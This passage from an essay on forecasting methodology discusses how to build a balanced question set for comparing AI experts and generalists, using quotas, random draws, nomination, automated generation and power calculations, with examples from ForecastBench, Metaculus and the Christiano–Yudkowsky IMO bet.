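Individual opponents can settle on a question with much less effort. In early 2022, Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on whether AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%.

Christiano said in advance that Yudkowsky would get one bit of "epistemic credit" if he won. A bit is a doubling of the odds. Yudkowsky had given the event a 16% chance and Christiano had given it 8%, so the outcome was twice as probable under Yudkowsky's view. If the event had not happened, the ratio would have been only 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, or about 0.13 bits. In his post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered more credit if Yudkowsky raised his 16% or also bet on whether AI would solve the hardest problem, which Christiano gave a 4% chance.

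He also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. With an 8% chance of gold, the question was worth about 0.8% of the maximum to him, roughly a third of what the median concerned participant could learn from the best 2030 crux in the adversarial collaboration.

Yudkowsky won in July 2025, when Google's Gemini officially reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with 35 points out of 42 (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). An experimental OpenAI model got the same score. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI reported testing it under the rules for human contestants, in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access.

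Christiano would have won under slightly different terms. Both systems solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, which is usually the hardest, so he was probably on the right side of the claim he gave a 4% chance. He would also have won if the bet had ended a year earlier, when the best system had reached only silver-medal level. The wording of the deadline could have caused trouble too. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the same event, originally had "by 2025" in its title, which a strict reader could take to exclude July 2025. Its organisers changed this to "by the end of 2025" a year before the result.

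Christiano had warned in a footnote that neither of them had thought carefully about the question and that it would be reasonable not to update much on the result. Part of the problem is that a medal measures only some mathematical abilities. A commenter on *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a post about a separate bet for money, objected that an Olympiad win would not mean AI had beaten humans at mathematics, because proving a major theorem takes different abilities. AI systems were solving open research problems by the following year, but the medal alone was not enough evidence to predict this.

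### Efficient but unrepresentative

Questions on which the two sides disagree are a very efficient way to find out which side forecasts them better. Suppose one group's probabilities are exactly right and the other group's differ from them by d on every question. The first group's expected lead on the Brier score is d² per question. If the questions are independent and close to even odds, the number needed for this lead to reach twice its standard error is about

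n = 4 / d²

A comparison needs 100 questions if the two groups' forecasts differ by 20 percentage points, but 1,600 if they differ by 5. An organiser with a limited budget therefore has good reason to choose questions on which the groups disagree.

But the result applies only to disputed questions. Suppose a target population has 1,000 questions, of which 100 are disputed. The experts lead by an average of 0.06 on the disputed questions, and the generalists lead by an average of 0.01 on the other 900. The experts would win a tournament of disputed questions by 0.06, although the generalists lead by 0.003 across all 1,000.

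Questions that divide AI experts and generalists are especially likely to depend on the same underlying factor, such as whether AI will soon act on its own, so 100 of them may amount to only a few independent tests.

A question with a high value of information is not necessarily an efficient way to compare the two groups' forecasting. The median sceptic and the median concerned participant both gave a 5% chance that researchers would find a convincing theoretical solution to the alignment problem by 2030. The question was one of the concerned group's best cruxes, because a yes would lower that group's probability of catastrophe from 25% to 2%. But both medians would get the same Brier score whatever happened, so the answer could not show which group forecast better.

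The concerned group's median forecast on the METR question was 25%, and the sceptics' was 1%, so the result will favour one group. The sceptics will lead by 0.062 in Brier score on that question if METR does not find the abilities described by the end of 2030, and the concerned group will lead by 0.418 if it does. Neither outcome would show which group better predicts how quickly hospitals adopt AI or how many junior programmers companies hire.

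## Designs for a balanced question set

To find out whether experts or generalists forecast AI better in general, an organiser needs questions that resemble the target population of questions, whether or not the two groups disagree about them. The organiser can set quotas for each type of question, draw questions at random from a larger pool, let each group nominate half, or have software write them. None of these designs removes every bias, but they affect different stages of question selection, so an organiser can combine them.

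### Quotas by type and deadline

Under a quota system, the organiser lists question types and deadlines, decides how many questions each combination should have, and then finds or writes enough questions to fill each quota.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes software that builds a balanced question set every two weeks. The software draws on four prediction platforms and five databases, and aims to take an equal number of questions from each, spread evenly over subjects. The database of armed conflicts held half of the available questions, and the quota cuts its share of the set to about a ninth.

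Quotas therefore correct a lopsided mix of topics only if there are enough questions to fill them. The platform run by RAND, a research organisation, had only 18 questions, while an equal share of 500 would have been about 56. Deadlines are even harder to balance than topics. The organisers balanced them by having forecasters answer each database question for eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. But the first comparison of people and AI systems could use only the four dates within 180 days, because the later forecasts could not yet be scored.

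Bias can also remain within each question type. An organiser could fill a quota of 50 adoption questions with questions about software companies' sales or about hospitals' use of AI, and the two sets might favour different groups. The choice of quota sizes could also favour one group.

Quotas that differ from the target population reduce precision somewhat. Suppose an organiser asks 175 benchmark questions and 175 diffusion questions, but benchmarks make up only a quarter of the target population. Weighting each diffusion question three times as heavily as each benchmark question restores the right mix. If the gap between experts and generalists varies equally within both types, the result is as precise as one from 280 questions in the right proportions, which is equivalent to losing 70 of the 350.

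### Random draws from a pool

For a random draw, the organiser lists every question that qualifies and selects from the list with a random number generator. This prevents the organiser's preferences, including unconscious ones, from affecting which of the listed questions are selected.

Metaculus randomly selects the questions for human forecasters in FutureEval, its series of tournaments for AI systems. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters answered 100 of the AI systems' questions, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. The organisers drew them at random from each week's questions, with some constraints to space them out.

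A sample drawn from a question pool represents only that pool. The staff of Metaculus write and curate its questions, largely choosing events of global importance over entertainment. The subjects range from elections to space, and AI is one of 17 categories. Every question resolves within a few months, so the results can't show who is better at forecasting several years ahead.

The pool can also change from one season to the next. In spring 2026, 33% of the yes-or-no questions for the AI systems resolved Yes, compared with the 20% Metaculus recorded in the second quarter of 2025. That change alone would reverse the ranking of a person who always said 15% and one who always said 40%, even though the organisers drew the professionals' questions at random in both seasons.

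A draw from a prediction platform reproduces the interests of the people who use it. Karger and colleagues counted the subjects of the questions available from each source, including Polymarket, a betting site:

| Platform | Questions | Sports | Science and technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 914 | 51% | 2% |
| Manifold | 372 | 17% | 18% |
| Metaculus | 722 | 2% | 24% |

A random sample of 100 questions would include about two on science and technology if drawn from Polymarket and 24 if drawn from Metaculus. ForecastBench also favors heavily traded questions because they tend to be better written, which gives popular subjects a further advantage. Databases don't correct the imbalance, since they supplied only one of the 259 science and technology questions.

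McCaslin and colleagues found that the AI questions on a platform lean towards capability, so choosing only those questions would not solve the problem. The main drawback of this design is that organisers have to build their own question pool to avoid that lean.

### Questions that come with a price

Forecasters can copy the public price of a prediction market question. ForecastBench gave participants the price from ten days before their forecasts were due. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. The model scored well because markets are usually accurate, so its score is weak evidence about its own judgement.

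Most participants would have done better to copy the market price. *The copier line* analyses 527 sets of forecasts, of which 442 were significantly less accurate than that price. On ForecastBench's index, where forecasting 50% on every question earns 50 points, the project's own AI models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have earned 70.9.

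The superforecasters saw the market prices too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." In a comparison of AI experts and generalists, prices could hide most of the difference between the groups. Suppose the experts would say 50% on their own and the generalists 20%, but both see a price of 30% and move four-fifths of the way towards it. They then answer 34% and 28%. If the event happens, the experts' Brier score on that question is better by 0.08 instead of 0.39.

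Organisers can withhold a question's market price, but forecasters can still look it up. It is safer to leave out questions that have an active market, or to write new ones. Many of the questions this excludes would be of little use anyway, because about half of ForecastBench's market questions were nearly settled already, with prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%.

### Nomination by both sides

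A study could let AI experts nominate half the questions and generalists the other half, under the same rules on sources, format and deadlines. Both groups would then answer every question without knowing which group had nominated it. Because neither group would set all the questions, the losing side would find it harder to complain about the test. The main drawback is the time the two groups would need to agree on the rules.

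Taking equal numbers of questions from each side does not make the set representative, though. In the earlier invented example, 20% of the questions in the target population are about benchmarks, and the generalists lead by 0.028. If the experts nominate only benchmark questions and the generalists only diffusion questions, half the set will be about benchmarks and the experts will win by 0.02. This can happen without cheating, since people tend to nominate what they know. Subjects that interest neither side, such as farming or local government, may not appear.

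If each side nominates questions and tries to win, the result will partly measure skill at choosing questions. A group that understands its opponents' mistakes can pick questions that expose them. Letting each side veto the other's questions would not help, because both would remove the ones they expected to lose, leaving mainly questions on which they agree. It would be better to ask each side for several times as many questions as the study needs and draw from both lists at random. The sides could also nominate only topics, while someone else chooses the indicators and thresholds.

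A third party could nominate the questions instead. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a July 2026 criticism of ForecastBench, proposes a contest on topics chosen by public and private decision-makers. It criticizes the benchmark for including questions such as whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. Decision-makers are Good Judgment's own clients, but the proposal would help anyone who wants to know whose forecasts a government should use, because a list of what officials want to know would come close to defining the target population of questions. However, officials may not think to ask about developments they haven't heard of.

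### Automated generation

Software can produce far more questions than a small team of writers can. Bosse and colleagues began with 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of revenue forecasts for large American companies. AI agents searched the web and drafted one to seven questions from each text, 14,073 in all, and other agents then added precise resolution criteria. Further agents graded every question on whether it rewarded research and good judgement, whether it was unambiguous, and whether an AI agent could resolve it. The researchers kept only questions with the top grade on all three. After they removed duplicates, 1,499 were left, about one in nine.

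The questions were due to resolve by the end of 2025. In January 2026, three AI agents looked up each answer, and a fourth, using a different model, helped to settle the 131 questions on which the three disagreed. A human forecaster then checked a random sample of 100 and found that the agents had given two wrong answers and failed to annul two questions that had no valid answer. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that the system resolves 4.9% of questions wrongly, with a 95% range of 1.6% to 9.8%. They also estimate that 3.9% of the questions need annulling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. Human forecasters who reviewed 149 of the questions rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and 25 as trivial or uninteresting.

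Automating question writing removes the influence of individual writers' preferences and makes large sets affordable. Metaculus now runs a contest with about 60 automatically written and resolved questions every two weeks. The remaining bias comes from the source texts, the AI model's tendencies and the filter. The filter discards eight of every nine questions, which can change the mix a great deal, and it favours questions about events that an AI agent can easily look up.

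Errors in resolution can also favour one side. Bosse and colleagues found that agents struggle to confirm that something obscure did not happen. On a question about additions to an American sanctions list, the agents wrongly treated a lack of search results as evidence that nothing had happened. Such mistakes turn a Yes into a No, which helps forecasters who gave lower probabilities. If the experts' probability is 20 points higher than the generalists', each mistake moves the score gap on that question by 0.4 in the generalists' favour. If 5% of all questions had this error, the average gap would move by 0.02. The two wrong answers in the checked sample were in opposite directions, so they show no such tilt, but two cases are too few to rule one out.

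A person needed 13 minutes on average to resolve a question carefully, even with AI assistance. Checking 350 questions by hand would therefore take about 76 hours, which is much less work than recruiting the forecasters. To adapt the system to AI, organisers would need to replace the news articles with sources such as technical reports, labour statistics, company accounts and draft laws. The proportions of those sources would work like quotas, and organisers would have to justify them in the same way.

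### How many questions are enough

Because both groups answer the same questions, the number of questions needed depends on how much the gap between their Brier scores varies from question to question, not on how much the scores themselves vary.

Suppose the gap has a standard deviation of 0.2. Organisers usually want an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the true average gap is some amount δ. For the usual 5% significance level, they need

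n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.2 / δ)²

independent questions. A result is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the additional 0.84 raises the chance of reaching that point from 50% to 80%. For a gap of 0.03, the formula gives (0.56 / 0.03)², or about 350.

| True average gap | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | 39 |
| 0.05 | 126 |
| 0.03 | 350 |
| 0.02 | 785 |
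| 0.01 | 3,140 |

When the Forecasting Research Institute scored its 2022 tournament, 38 questions had resolved. With that many questions, a study can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.09 or more. The tournament found an overall tie, but it could easily have missed a lead of 0.03 for either group. This comparison is rough because the institute used standardised scores.

The standard deviation of 0.2 is an assumption, and the number of questions needed rises with its square. If it were 0.3, detecting a gap of 0.03 would take almost 800 questions. It can also be much smaller when forecasts are similar. *The copier line* reports a margin of error for superforecasters against the market price that implies a standard deviation of only about 0.065, but those superforecasters had seen a recent price before they answered. Organisers should therefore measure the standard deviation in a pilot study.

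In a small set, a single question can decide the result. *Challenges in Evaluating Forecaster Performance* describes a forecaster who beat the crowd on most of a set's unlikely events but did badly on one question with a middling probability. That question explained most of the variance in the scores.

Related questions further increase the number of questions needed. If the questions come in groups of five, and the gaps within each group have a correlation of 0.3, the organisers need 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as many, or about 770 instead of 350. Metaculus gives some related questions less weight in its tournaments for AI systems. In spring 2026, removing those weights left the same ten systems at the top, but the weights would probably matter more in a set entirely about AI.

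Forecasters' time is the largest expense. ForecastBench guaranteed 39 superforecasters $1,000 each, and they produced an average of eight responses to each of 200 questions, which works out to $195 per question. At the same rate, 350 questions for two groups would cost about $137,000 before any bonuses, and AI experts may charge more.

### A protocol for experts and generalists

A workable study could combine quotas, random draws and several kinds of question writer. The organisers would first define the target population in a sentence, such as "questions about AI that a government department might ask, that can be answered from a public source, and that fall due within two years". They would then divide these questions by type, with four of the types that Murphy and colleagues use (inputs, capabilities, adoption and impacts), and by deadline (six months, one year or two years).

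Next, the organisers would set the weight of each type. They could ask a few dozen officials to divide 100 questions among the four types, then average the answers. The average might be 15% for inputs, 25% for capabilities, 35% for adoption and 25% for impacts. The organisers would publish these weights before anyone made a forecast.

AI researchers, economists who study technology, and an automated system would each write a third of the candidate questions, with at least 100 candidates for each of the 12 combinations of type and deadline. The organisers would draw 44 questions from each combination, for a total of 528. Metaculus annulled 30 of its 327 questions in spring 2026, and at that rate about 480 would remain. If the questions were independent and the gap had a standard deviation of 0.2, the study could detect an overall gap of about 0.027 and a gap of about 0.05 within each type.

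Organisers should set thresholds by a rule rather than by judging what looks reasonable. For a quantity with a past record, they could add a randomly chosen multiple (half, one or two) of the previous year's change to the present value. They could also ask for percentiles, which would let them score each forecast at many thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists questions of this kind among the changes planned for autumn 2026.

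The organisers also have to set the exclusion rules before collecting forecasts. They would void a question only if its source stopped publishing, or if two readers who had not seen the forecasts independently decided that the criteria could not settle it. They would keep questions that turned out to be easy. Because voiding questions can favour one group, the final report would include the overall result with all voided questions counted as Yes, and again with all counted as No.

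The organisers would assign each question at random to eight experts and eight generalists, so that nobody could choose which questions to answer and neither group would benefit from a larger crowd. The institute's panel has 60 superforecasters, so each would answer about 70 questions. Both groups would forecast in the same week, without seeing market prices and before any discussion between them. Each group's score would be the Brier score of its median forecast.

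The organisers would score the forecasts after six months, one year and two years. Each time, they would count all the questions whose deadlines had passed, and only those, even if events in questions with later deadlines had already happened. Karger and colleagues scored unresolved market questions against the latest crowd forecast. The organisers should avoid this method because, although it produces early results, it rewards people for agreeing with a platform's users.

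### Whose weights?

An obvious objection is that no neutral weighting exists. An AI safety team and a labour ministry want forecasts of different things, and averaging the opinions of officials only replaces the organisers' priorities with theirs. This is true, and no sampling method can fix it. But organisers don't have to settle the matter for everyone. If they publish the gap for each type of question, readers can apply their own weights. The gaps and weights in this table are invented:

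| Type | Gap | Officials' weights | AI safety team | Labour ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | +0.01 | 15% | 20% | 10% |
| Capabilities | +0.08 | 25% | 60% | 10% |
| Adoption | −0.04 | 35% | 10% | 30% |
| Impacts | −0.05 | 25% | 10% | 50% |
| Overall gap | | −0.005 | +0.041 | −0.028 |

The safety team should listen to the experts and the ministry to the generalists, and both can reach that conclusion from the same study. The report should also give the break-even share for each type. In this case, if the other three types keep their relative sizes, the experts take the lead once capabilities make up more than 29% of the total. Because the gaps between the two groups are uncertain, the true break-even share could be anywhere from about 12% to 47% with 120 questions of each type. A reader whose weight on capabilities falls in that range should treat the ranking as undecided.

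The choice of types is open to the same objection as the choice of weights. A hospital manager may care about one small part of adoption, where the gap could differ from the average. Publishing the forecasts and outcomes for every question would let the manager regroup them, but an estimate based on only a handful of relevant questions would be very imprecise. Regrouping also makes it easy to find a category in which a favoured side wins. When two equally good groups are compared on four types, the chance of a significant difference on at least one type by luck is about 19%. Organisers should therefore fix the main types in advance and label any later grouping as exploratory.

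Many readers would not need an overall ranking. If the gaps in the table were real, a government that wanted both kinds of forecast could ask the experts about capabilities and the generalists about impacts.
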